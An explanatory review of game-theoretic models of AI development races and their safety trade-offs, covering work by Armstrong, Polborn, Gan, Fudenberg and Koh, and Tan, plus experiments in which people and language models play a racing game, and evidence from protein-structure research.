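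However, more teams don't always make disaster more likely. Another team increases competition, but it also raises the expected capability of the best team, which can then take more precautions without falling behind. For example, when teams know only their own capability, with μ at 1 and enmity at 0.1, adding a third team lowers the chance of disaster from 39.4% to 37.5%.

Armstrong and colleagues also report in the abstract that information increases the risk, which they found surprising. In the table, teams that know nothing are always at least as safe as the others, but in the last row, teams that know everyone's capabilities are safer than teams that know only their own. When enmity is moderate, a leader that knows it is well ahead can be careful, while one that doesn't know this has to guard against a close rival that may not exist.

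### How much depends on winner-takes-all

In this model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small the difference. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a forum post, argues that this all-or-nothing rule drives the result. If two teams are level, either can win the whole race by giving up a tiny amount of safety, so both keep cutting safety. The post suggests that a more realistic model would allow for a slightly slower developer getting lucky and finishing first.

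With the cliff removed, the post derives a rule for two developers. A developer should move resources from safety to speed only if

(proportional loss of safety) / (proportional gain in the chance of winning) < proportional loss if the rival wins.

For example, suppose a developer has a 50% chance of winning, and its system would be safe with 90% probability. It could raise its chance of winning to 51%, a relative gain of 2%, by reducing the probability of safety to 89.1%, a relative loss of 1%. The left side of the rule is then 1% divided by 2%, or one half. Suppose also that a safe system built by its rival would be worth 70% as much to the developer as a safe system of its own. If the rival is equally careful, the developer loses 30% of the value of winning when the rival wins. This is less than one half, so it shouldn't speed up. If the rival's system is only half as likely to be safe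 as the developer's, the loss is 65%, and speeding up is worthwhile.

According to this rule, a very careful rival gives a developer a reason to be more careful too, because losing to that rival is less bad. A developer that wrongly believes its rivals are reckless may therefore take risks it would otherwise avoid.

The budget example has no cliff either, since a laboratory's chance of winning rises gradually with its speed, but two equal laboratories still put a third of their budgets into speed and the other two thirds into safety. Competition can therefore reduce safety without a cliff, though a cliff makes the reduction much larger. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, two teams that know they are equally capable choose zero safety.

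A commenter on the post adds that developers can often earn a lot without being first, which also makes the drop in payoff from first place less steep. Another commenter suggests treating AI development as hundreds of short rounds, in each of which developers with slightly better systems gain more money and staff. Askell and colleagues also consider a race without a finish line, in which companies compete to stay ahead. They think companies would still have a reason to hurry, particularly when the gap between them is small.

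### Leaders, laggards and what they know

Competitors are rarely equal. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines races in which one state is ahead of the other. The budget example shows why the two might make different choices. Suppose that failure means losing only the prize, and that one of two laboratories gets 3.2 times as much speed from each dollar as the other. The leader then puts 25% of its budget into speed and the laggard 40%. The laggard takes more risk because it will probably not win anyway, so a reduction in the value of winning matters less to it.

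The leader wins two thirds of the time. The overall chance of failure is 30%, compared with 33% when the laboratories are equal, so helping the laggard catch up would make this race more dangerous, although the laggard would become more careful.

Knowing who is ahead raises the risk here as well, even without a cliff. If neither laboratory knew, each would put 27% into speed, and the chance of failure would be 27% instead of 30%. When they find out, the laggard takes much more risk and the leader only a little less. But learning about a rival can also reassure the leader. In the first row of the table for Armstrong and colleagues' model, there is a 56% chance that one team is so far ahead that, once both teams know it, the leader takes no risk at all.

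Emery-Xu, Park and Trager study information about rivals in *Information Hazards in AI Races*. In their model, as in the others, competitors choose between performance and safety. The paper also mentions one explanation for why countries have rarely used biological weapons, which is that the weapons are quite likely to infect the user. That risk resembles a higher D in the budget example, where a larger shared loss makes both laboratories more careful.

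In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager examine how the price of computing power affects such a race. If the competitors are alike, a higher price improves safety only if extra resources increase performance by more than they increase safety. For example, suppose a higher price makes every developer buy half as much computing power. If this halves performance but reduces safety by only 30%, the systems become safer relative to their performance. If safety needs the most computing power, a higher price has the opposite effect.

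They also find that a large enough subsidy to a single developer can make the chance of disaster arbitrarily low. Smaller subsidies typically help if they go to a developer that considers safety much more difficult than its competitors do, but often make disaster more likely if the developer considers it only somewhat more difficult. A government that wants to support the more careful company would therefore have to know how much more careful it is.

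### When any developer can cause the disaster

In the models discussed so far, only the winner's system can cause a disaster. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, assumes instead that every developer eventually builds a working system and that any of these systems can cause a catastrophe that harms everyone. His first example is the fear among scientists in the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme of the Second World War, that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. If one country's bomb had done so, the other country's caution would not have protected it.

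Each of Polborn's N developers decides how much freedom x to give its system. More freedom makes the system stronger but also more dangerous. The chance of catastrophe depends only on the largest x that anyone chooses. If there is no catastrophe, a developer wins with probability

xᵅ / (sum of xᵅ over all developers),

where α measures how decisive a small advantage is. With α = 3, a developer whose system has 10% more freedom than its only rival's wins 57% of the time. With α = 30, it wins 95% of the time. The winner gains π, the losers gain nothing, and a catastrophe costs every developer 1.

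A developer that is more cautious than the most reckless one gives up some of its chance of winning without making anyone safer. So in equilibrium, all developers give their systems the same freedom, even if some care much less about winning. The developer that values winning most limits how safe an equilibrium can be, because it has the most to gain from giving its systems more freedom than the others do. It is also always an equilibrium for every developer to give its systems as much freedom as possible, since no developer can reduce the danger alone.

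If the danger rises in proportion to x, the chance of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium is

απ(N − 1) / [απ(N − 1) + N(N + π)],

unless even complete freedom is less dangerous than this. The table sets π at 0.1, so that winning is worth only a tenth of what a catastrophe costs.

| Developers | Chance of catastrophe, α = 3 | Chance of catastrophe, α = 30 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 6.7% | 42% |
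| 3 | 6.1% | 39% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 32% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 21% |

A single developer would take no risk, because it has nobody to beat. Two developers that stopped at the highest safe level would each expect to gain 0.05, but when they compete and α is 3, each expects to lose 0.02. Both would therefore prefer that nobody had developed the technology, even though neither values winning very highly.

A race is most dangerous when there are two developers, provided that neither values winning more than it fears a catastrophe. With ten developers, a slightly stronger system rarely changes who wins, so each developer gains little from taking another risk. But each would still suffer the full harm of a catastrophe because, as Polborn puts it, "dead is dead, no matter how many other players die."

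The budget example with a shared loss gives the opposite result because a laboratory's failure matters there only if that laboratory wins. With ten laboratories, each wins a tenth of the time, so a riskier design adds much less to its expected losses. In Polborn's model, a riskier design adds the same amount however many developers there are. Whether more competitors increase the danger therefore depends partly on whether a system that loses the race can still cause a catastrophe.

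For AI, whose precautions matter most may depend on the type of disaster. If the first very powerful system could prevent anyone else from building one, only the winner's precautions would matter. If many systems could help someone make a biological weapon, the least careful developer would matter most, even if it had few customers. In that case, more competitors could also raise the chance that one of them is unusually reckless. Polborn's comparison omits this effect because it holds constant how much the most eager developer values winning.

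Polborn also assumes that the only downside of caution is lost strength, and that developers can take more risk without spending more. He expects his main results to hold if investing in the technology costs money, but developers that value winning much less than the others might then stay behind.

In his model, if both developers are at the safest equilibrium, neither wants to take more risk, and they are stuck at a more dangerous one only because each expects the other to be reckless. This differs from the prisoner's dilemma to which AI races are usually compared, where each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Reassurance can be enough when each side wants to be careful if the other is, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma both sides would break an agreement that nobody enforces. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum essay, also disputes the usual comparison.

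### More firms, and racing at a loss

A year later, Polborn and two colleagues reached a different conclusion about the number of competitors. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety.

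They find that dividing an industry's fixed pool of resources among more firms increases its total speed and also the chance that AGI, once built, causes a disaster. Each firm has less to spend, and the industry as a whole moves money from safety to speed. As in the budget example, more competitors make the eventual winner less careful.

Firms expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of firms does not exceed a critical level. Above that level, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. In an article from the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would harm a firm even if it had left the market, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

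The budget example contains a simpler version of this trap. With four laboratories and a shared loss of 100, each expects to lose 9 by racing. If one left, the other three would each put 25% into speed, and the one that left would expect to lose 25, because it would still suffer from a failure but have no chance of the prize. All four therefore keep racing, although they would all be better off if none did.

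*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar situation, the "suicide region," in which firms invest and release as fast as they can even though they expect to lose money. The paper assumes that the winner takes nearly everything and that the catastrophe would harm everyone, so a firm can't avoid the danger by staying out. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) also study races in which all competitors share the risk of disaster.

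In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on the chance of disaster reverses at the critical number of firms. When there are few firms, extra resources can make disaster less likely, because each firm can spend more on safety as well as on speed. Limiting computing power could therefore make AI less safe when there are few firms and safer when there are many.

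A company can sometimes help itself by promising to go slower. According to UChicago Harris, rivals in the model also slow down if the promise is credible, which can leave everyone better off. In the budget example with two laboratories and no shared loss, suppose one laboratory commits to putting only 25% of its budget into speed instead of 33%. The other then cuts its share to 31%. With a prize of 100, the laboratory that made the promise expects to earn 33.5 instead of 33.3, and its rival expects 38.2. The chance of failure falls from 33% to 28%.

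The careful laboratory gains very little here, and most of the benefit goes to its competitor. If the competitor doesn't believe the promise, it stays at 33%, and the careful laboratory earns 32.1, less than it would have earned by racing. A company therefore has a reason to show outsiders how much it spends on safety, although rivals may also learn from this evidence how far along it is.

### When speed and safety are not opposites

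All of these models assume that safety slows a developer down or makes its system weaker, but some safety work has the opposite effect. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, made language models both better behaved and more useful.

The budget example can include this. Suppose that each dollar a laboratory spends on safety also adds to its speed, but only a fraction θ as much as a dollar spent directly on speed. Two competing laboratories then put

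x = (1 − 3θ) / (3 − 3θ)

of their budgets into speed. If θ is one fifth, this share falls from a third to a sixth. If θ is one third or more, they put everything into safety. Safety research therefore doesn't need to be the fastest way to win in order to survive competition, because it also protects the prize. With more laboratories, it has to contribute more, but never more than half as much as direct spending on speed.

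This applies only to safety work that helps a developer compete. Tests for dangerous abilities usually don't, so competition would still reduce spending on them.

Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies, which also gain from being early, don't keep making their products less safe. They think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers already make these companies bear more of the cost of unsafe products. Such pressures can stop competition from pushing safety below a certain level. If a law required the two laboratories in the budget example to spend at least 90% of their money on safety, each would still win half the time. Each would expect to earn 45 instead of 33, because the winner's system would fail much less often.

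## Shared catastrophe: why each laboratory counts only part of the risk

A laboratory can have a reason to hurry even if there is no prize for coming first. If a disaster at any one laboratory would ruin them all, a laboratory that speeds up gets the whole benefit of finishing sooner, while most of the added risk falls on others, and the part that falls on others is the hazard externality.

Suppose three laboratories are worth 100 each. Finishing a month earlier is worth 2 to a laboratory, but adds one percentage point to the chance of a disaster that would wipe out all three. The laboratory gains 2 and loses an expected 1, so it speeds up. Its two rivals also lose 1 each. When all three speed up, each gains 2 and loses 3. The public's losses don't enter the calculation.

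### What a month of delay is worth

The economist Li Gan separates this effect from the contest for first place in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a working paper dated November 2026. His model covers the period from when AI can automate the engineering work in AI research to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. At full speed, these get 50%, 5% and 45% respectively, and the period lasts 18 months.

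Research speeds up as the models improve, because they help with it. Computing power also doubles every six months, though four times as much of it only doubles the pace. If capability research gets a share x of the computing power, the length of the period in months, T, follows from

2^(T/12) = 1 + 1.83 × √(0.5/x).

Halving research to 25% adds only about four months, because the slower laboratory reaches each later stage with more computing power.

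The danger in this model is loss of control over AI. Having a model of a given capability is dangerous for as long as the laboratory has it, and training a stronger one is dangerous because nobody yet knows how it will behave. At any moment the hazard is

[h(F) + k(F) × pace of progress] × e^(−S),

where F is capability, h and k measure the two kinds of danger, and S is accumulated safety knowledge. A year of safety research at the 5% share cuts the hazard at every later stage to 36% of what it would have been. Adding up the hazard over the whole period gives H, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Gan sets this chance at 75% for full speed, which makes H about 1.39. He assumes that three quarters of it comes in the second half of the capability scale, which takes only the last three months.

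Slowing down gives safety research more time before each dangerous stage, but it also prolongs each stage. The value of a month is the net amount by which one more month of delay reduces H. At full speed, the extra knowledge reduces H by about 0.11 and the longer exposure adds about 0.03, so the value is 0.083. If all three laboratories delayed by a month, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 73%.

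### Why racing laboratories don't wait

A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the value of all three. If no catastrophe occurs, each laboratory keeps a basic value, and one also wins a prize worth as much as the three basic values combined. A laboratory that arrives a year ahead of two level rivals wins the prize 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three are level.

Suppose first that a common rule sets the same research share for every laboratory, at the level that maximizes their combined payoff. No laboratory can get ahead, so the only reason to hurry is that profits lose 0.25% of their value with each month of delay. The laboratories accept another month of delay whenever its benefit is at least as large as that loss.

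A laboratory that decides alone makes a different calculation. If it delays by a month, only the danger from its own models falls, which lowers the industry's hazard by a third of the value of a month. All three laboratories benefit, but it counts only its own benefit. In return it gives up 0.25% through later profits and 2.5% through worse odds of winning the prize. A third of the value of a month must therefore exceed 2.75%, so the whole value must exceed 8.25%. In general, a racing laboratory accepts a month of delay only if its value is at least

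Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of laboratories, r the monthly discount rate, π the prize's share of the industry's total value, and κ a measure of how much a month's lead improves the odds of winning. Here Nr is 0.75% and the contest adds 7.5%.

| Situation | Value a month must have | Share for capability research | Length of period | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
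| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Separate decisions, no reward for speed | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Reward for speed, but each laboratory counts all the hazard it adds | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |

The common rule is almost a pause at first. But computing power grows about 2,900-fold in 69 months, so by the end 0.06% of it is more than all the computing power the laboratory had at the start. If the rule could delay arrival by no more than 12 months, the best common share would be 7.7%, with a 47% chance of catastrophe.

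### How much the contest explains

How much of the risk is attributed to the reward for speed depends on which distortion is removed first. Removing the reward for speed first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the reduction that a common rule achieves. If the laboratories first had to count all the hazard they add, the chance would fall to 33%, and removing the reward for speed afterwards would account for only 39% of the total reduction.

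The order matters because the two effects multiply. A laboratory that counts a third of the hazard will wait only if a month of delay is three times as valuable, whatever its reason for hurrying. This raises the contest's 2.5% to 7.5%. Gan therefore reports both orders and their average, and repeats the calculation with a lower risk.

| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | Chance under a common rule | Contest's share if removed first | Contest's share if removed second | Average |
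| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 75% | 6% | 91% | 39% | 65% |
| 25% | 4% | 69% | 20% | 44% |

At the lower risk, the hazard externality accounts for more of the gap, on average, than the contest does. The common rule still slows the laboratories a great deal, to about 48 months by the formula for T.

### Where the numbers come from, and where they fail

All these figures are scenario assumptions or follow from them, rather than estimates of what real laboratories do or of how dangerous AI is. The 18 months, the 75% and the number of laboratories come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which chose them by judgment. Gan also assumed the 50% research share, then set the strength of the contest so that racing laboratories would choose that share. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be for laboratories to race this fast, not whether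 they do.

For some inputs, no strength of contest produces the assumed race. This happens, for example, when the period is shorter than about 13 months, and the AI Futures Project's median forecasts for it range from 9 to 18 months. A shorter period concentrates the same danger into less time, so hurrying through it avoids more exposure and a month of delay is worth less. If the contest keeps its original strength, laboratories facing a 9- or 12-month period put 95% of their computing power into capability research, the most the model allows.

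The calibration also fails if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%. At 10%, a month of delay is worth 0.63%, which is less than the 0.75% that laboratories require even without a contest. They would then go faster than the assumed race even with no reward for being first. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10%, though they did not ask the researchers to assume full-speed development. If the risk is that low, discounting and the hazard externality are enough to explain a fast race without the contest.

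The calibration also fails if waiting reduces the risk too little. This happens if a year's pause would still leave the risk above about 49% (the baseline is 40%), or if more than about 79% of the danger comes from having powerful models rather than from training stronger ones (the baseline is half). If nobody learned anything from safety research, delay would only add exposure, and even a common rule would not slow the laboratories.

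The laboratories' payoffs exclude revenue from customers during the period and harm to the public. A pace of 69 months is therefore best for the laboratories jointly, not for society. Including the public's losses from a catastrophe would favour an even slower pace, while including people's gains from better models could favour a faster one.

### More laboratories, or one careful one

As the number of laboratories grows, each counts a smaller part of the risk and has more rivals from whom it could take the prize. When there are two laboratories, they put 11% of their computing power into capability research. The share rises to 50% with three laboratories and reaches the limit of 95% with four. The chance of catastrophe rises from 53% with two laboratories to 75% with three and 81% with four.

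This assumes that an additional laboratory spreads the same danger over more companies. If each laboratory adds its own danger, competition has the strongest effect with three laboratories, and with more than three, each may race more slowly. Total risk still rises with the number of laboratories in every case Gan calculates, up to five. In Polborn's model, by contrast, more developers can lower the danger because only the most reckless system matters.

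If one of three laboratories cuts its research to 0.06% on its own, the other two slow only from 50% to 35%. They slow because each now has almost an even chance of winning the prize, so it has more to lose in a catastrophe, and another month's lead increases its chance of winning by a smaller proportion. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction from applying the same limit to all three. With a smaller prize, the others might even speed up in response to a slight slowdown.

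A joint promise wouldn't hold either, because each laboratory would gain by breaking it. At the pace the common rule sets, another month of delay is worth 0.25%, but a racing laboratory would choose to wait only if the month were worth at least 8.3%.

### If laboratories published every capability finding

If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, all three would always work from the same knowledge. None could get ahead, so the contest would disappear, and so would the hazard externality. Extra research by one laboratory would add only a third as much hazard as extra research by all three, but it would also bring that laboratory's own arrival forward by only a third as much. Because the added hazard and the benefit would shrink in the same proportion, each laboratory would weigh them as the industry would, and the average research share would fall to 0.06%, the share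 under the common rule.

Leaks slow the race here because complete and immediate publication leaves a laboratory no lead to lose. A laboratory with a short lead can still lose it, which is why a shorter lead was earlier a reason to cut testing short. Gan points out that actual publication comes with delays, which bring part of the contest back, and that laboratories would keep some research private. Published findings also reach foreign competitors, whom the model leaves out. The only danger in the model is loss of control, so it doesn't count the harm that someone might do deliberately with a published method.

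### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, the US president and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to have an internal team check that these controls work. They also agreed to appoint an independent outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI.

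In Gan's model it would not slow the race, because each laboratory would gain as much from speed as before. It could still reduce the danger by increasing safety work. If every laboratory raised its safety share from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. The chance would fall further if the laboratories didn't respond to the lower danger by moving 75% of their computing power into capability research. Under a common rule, the same safety share would bring the chance down to 4%.

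A fall of 21 points would be a considerable success for a voluntary agreement, but the accord doesn't require a 25% safety share. The model also can't show how well the audits would work, for instance whether an auditor would find a dangerous fault and get the company to act on it.

### When high risk rules out racing

In Gan's model, each laboratory chooses one research share and keeps to it, so it can't reward a rival for slowing down. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh study two firms that watch each other and can change speed at any time. Safety improves steadily, but more slowly than the firms can advance. There is no danger as long as the leading firm stays within the level that safety work can handle. Beyond it, a disaster may end both firms' profits at any time.

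Suppose that safety improves half as fast as a racing firm advances and, for simplicity, that the risk beyond the safe level is constant. A year of racing raises a firm's profits by about 20% and lowers its rival's by about 10%. If both firms advance only as fast as safety improves, each gives up about 5% of profit growth a year, but a firm that slows down alone gives up about 10%.

- If it is below 5% a year, the firms cannot sustain a safe pace, because racing is worth more to each of them than safety.
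- Between 5% and 10%, both would prefer the safe pace, but each will race if it expects the other to race whatever it does.
- Above 10%, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium. A firm in the lead would gain by slowing down for a while, even if its rival kept going.

The two limits are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, where g is the speed of safety progress relative to racing, α is the effect of a firm's progress on its own profits, and β is the effect on its rival's profits. Faster safety progress lowers both limits. If safety progressed at three quarters of the speed of racing, the limits would be 2.5% and 5%.

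Firms that are already far beyond the safe level may race even when the risk is high, because the danger continues while they wait for safety to catch up. A long wait can leave them worse off than racing.

Secrecy also makes a safe pace harder to sustain. If each firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival releases a product, a firm could race in secret and build a lead before the other reacted. With a risk of 6% a year and profits discounted at 15% a year, the firms in the example can keep to the safe pace only if they learn of each other's progress within about two years. If the risk is 5.5%, they must learn of it within about one year. If the risk is above 10%, they can keep to the safe pace however long the delay.

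In an earlier model by Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops development cannot restart, and the danger comes from developing the technology further, not from having it. If firms see at once when a rival stops, they will go no further than the point where the risk added by the next step equals the proportional increase in profit. Greater danger lowers this limit. In one example, raising the initial hazard from 0.2 to 0.4 lowers it from about 3.5 units of development to 1.7.

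If each firm is slow to learn that the other has stopped, there can also be an equilibrium in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. If each firm thinks it likely enough that the other will never stop, every equilibrium has this outcome. Faster news doesn't always help, because a firm that expects to hear quickly may prefer to let its rival stop first.

### The suicide region

David Tan, who first posted *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* in December 2025, argues that even an enormous disaster would not deter competitors. In his model, the first of two players to deploy a very powerful AI system pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe and the player gains V. Otherwise, a disaster costs both players D. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

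- for deploying first: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- for coming second: −(1 − π)D.

The disaster appears in both lines and cancels out, so each player wants to be first whenever πV exceeds I.

Suppose V is 30, π is 80%, I is 10 and D is 100. Deploying first is then worth −6 and coming second −20, so a player deploys even though it expects to lose. If D doubles to 200, the payoffs fall to −26 and −40, and the player still deploys. In both cases it deploys once V passes 12.5, but it expects a profit only once V passes 37.5 in the first case and 62.5 in the second. The range of V between the deployment threshold and the profit threshold is the suicide region, which widens as D increases.

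A larger potential disaster can even make a player hurry more if it trusts itself more than its rival. Suppose it thinks the rival's system would be safe only 70% of the time. Its expected loss from coming second is then 30 instead of 20 when D is 100, and 60 instead of 40 when D is 200.

These payoffs leave out the possibility that neither player deploys, which would be worth 0 to both. Tan assumes that the race is under way and that a player who waits will see its rival deploy. He contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which the side that waits can survive, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. He also discusses a 2025 model from the RAND Corporation, in which two players decide before the race begins whether to cooperate. In that model, mutual restraint is stable if a disaster would be harmful enough.

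### Why the models disagree about danger

The models differ mainly in what a firm achieves by slowing down.

| Model | If one firm slows down or waits | If a disaster becomes more likely or more costly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* | Its rival deploys anyway | Costlier disaster: no slower, and possibly faster |
| *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* | Its own part of the hazard falls | Higher hazard: slower, if waiting makes AI safer |
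| *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | If it leads, the danger can stop until its rival catches up, and the rival may then slow down too | Higher hazard: a safe pace becomes easier to sustain |
| *Racing to Ruin* | Its rival may stop after learning of it | Higher hazard: an earlier stop, if news travels fast |

How laboratories respond to greater danger also depends on its source. In Gan's model, raising the hazard at every level of capability makes each month of delay more valuable, so laboratories facing the same competition slow down. If the danger is greater because safety research is less productive, a month of delay achieves less and they may speed up. When safety research is a quarter less productive than in the baseline, racing laboratories put 95% of their computing power into capability research and the chance of catastrophe reaches 89%.

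The disagreement affects what to expect after a serious but survivable accident. Tan thinks such an accident would change little unless it led governments to change what the winner gains or must pay. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms that came to see the risk as higher could switch from racing to a safe pace, provided each could observe the other. A laboratory convinced that its rivals will go ahead regardless has no reason to wait, even if they would have slowed down too.

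## What people, AI models and industries do under racing pressure

In the race models, developers give up safety because they fear losing to a rival. Two studies from 2026 test this idea with a game in which people or AI models play the developers. Evidence from real competition comes from other fields, such as biology, aviation and hospital care.

### A race for a £2 prize

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) describe a game in which two players each run a company in a technology race. They recruited 471 people online, and 340 finished the experiment.

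In each round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe without seeing the other's choice. Safe moves a player's company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also earns more immediately, with two Unsafe players getting 2 units each and two Safe players getting 1 each. If one player chooses Unsafe and the other Safe, the Unsafe player gets 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The game lasts at least five rounds. From the fifth onwards, it has a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average. Whoever is ahead at the end wins another 100 units, worth £2, and players who tie share them.

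Each time the winner chose Unsafe adds to the risk that they lose everything they earned in the game. This risk is a fixed maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe. If the maximum is 60%, a winner who chose Unsafe in a third of the rounds has a 20% chance of ending up with nothing. Players who tie face the same kind of risk, but losers face none. The maximum was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the participant's group.

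The table shows what a player earns on average, in units, from two simple strategies.

| Player's strategy | Rival's strategy | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always Safe | Always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Always Safe | Always Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

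When the maximum is 10%, two Unsafe players earn slightly more than two Safe ones, and their choice harms nobody outside the game, so choosing Unsafe is not a mistake. With the higher maximums, two Safe players earn much more than two Unsafe ones, but each could gain by occasionally choosing Unsafe. In a nine-round game against someone who always chooses Safe, a single Unsafe round wins the whole prize, because the smallest lead decides the race, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model. That one round raises a player's expected earnings from 59 to 103 if the maximum is 60%, and to 99 if it is 90%.

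From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. However, the 10% group played months later than the others and drew far more of its players from South Africa, and the difference was no longer statistically significant in an analysis that allowed for players' backgrounds. Contrary to predictions Fernández Domingos and Han made before collecting any data, people were no more careful at 90% than at 60%, and those who chose riskier gambles in a separate task did not choose Unsafe more often.

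The paper's title claims more than the data support. The finding in it comes from an analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han added after their predictions had failed. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player who was one step further behind was more likely to choose Unsafe next, by enough to raise a 50% chance to about 57%. This effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). After other combinations of choices, the estimates imply that being behind made almost no difference or made players slightly more likely to choose Safe.

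The rules also give a trailing player a reason to choose Unsafe. A player who is certain to lose earns 1.4 more units per round from Unsafe and can't suffer the setback. The laggard in the budget example took more risk for a similar reason.

Participants seemed to respond more strongly to what their rival had just done. A participant with a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe would have about a 65% chance if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. But some pairs may have played aggressively throughout, regardless of the last move. Fernández Domingos and Han had planned in advance an analysis that allows for differences between pairs. In that analysis, the figure was 57% and the effect narrowly missed statistical significance. They do not claim to have shown that one player's choice caused the other's.

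Everyone in the experiment played against a rival, so it can't show how much risk competition adds. The setback also affected only the player who took the risk, whereas much of the harm in an AI disaster would fall on others. An individual playing for £2 has no safety staff, regulator or reputation to think about. The most useful result for the race models may be that participants did not play more safely when the maximum risk rose from 60% to 90%.

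### The same game with AI models

The two designers of the experiment then joined a larger team that had language models play the game. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models with the human players over the first five rounds.

| Player | Share of Unsafe choices |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
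| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

A model can come close to the human average and still play differently from people. Pham and colleagues sorted the games into eleven common patterns of play. People's games appeared in all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's fell into three. The best predictor of a player's choices was the rival's last move for people and Claude Sonnet 5, the gap between the companies for GPT-5-nano, and the maximum risk for two of the Gemini models.

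The effect of falling behind depended on the instructions. In games with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading. When the prompt described the company's executive as very willing to take risks, it chose Unsafe 50% of the time when it was last and 63% when it was leading. GPT-5.4-nano, without such a description, chose Unsafe about 85% of the time whatever its position.

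Game theory did not predict these results well. Fernández Domingos and Han had built a model of a population in which players copy whichever strategies earn most. With its main settings, the model predicts that players choose Unsafe 99% of the time at a maximum risk of 10%, 98% at 60% and 2% at 90%. People's choices did not change so suddenly, and the model matched them best when its simulated players paid little attention to payoffs. This is a reason to doubt the sharp thresholds in race models, where a small change in the prize or the danger can switch every developer from careful to reckless.

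The AI models may not have understood the game. When Pham and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small, freely available model, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but could work out how a round changed the players' positions only 22% of the time. Its choices also depended on the story used to present the game. With a story about technology companies, it never chose Unsafe at any level of risk, but with other stories and the same rules, it chose Unsafe up to a third of the time.

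The study is therefore weak evidence of how companies behave. Researchers might have concluded that competition hardly tempts developers to take risks if they had tested only GPT-5-nano, or the opposite if they had tested only the Gemini models. The results are more useful as a warning to researchers who simulate AI races with language models. They would also matter if companies let AI agents decide how long to test a product, though testing the agents on that task would be much more informative than a £2 game.

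### Scientists racing to publish

The best evidence that racing reduces quality comes from structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. They deposit each structure in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which records how well it fits the experimental data. Researchers can use this fit to measure how carefully a team worked, separately from how important its topic was. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used these records to compare about 20,000 newly solved structures.

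Important proteins attract more competitors. Hill and Stein measured a protein's importance by predicting how often other scientists would cite its structure, using only facts known before anyone had solved it, such as the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it. Scientists working on proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations were over 60% more likely to be in a race with another team than those working on proteins at the 10th percentile. They also finished about two and a half months sooner, and the quality of their structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

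The difficulty of studying important proteins seems to explain little of the lower quality of work on them. When Hill and Stein controlled for protein size, which predicts difficulty well, the effect of importance on quality shrank by only a tenth. They also found that the same scientists did worse work on their more important projects, so the result isn't just due to careless scientists choosing popular topics.

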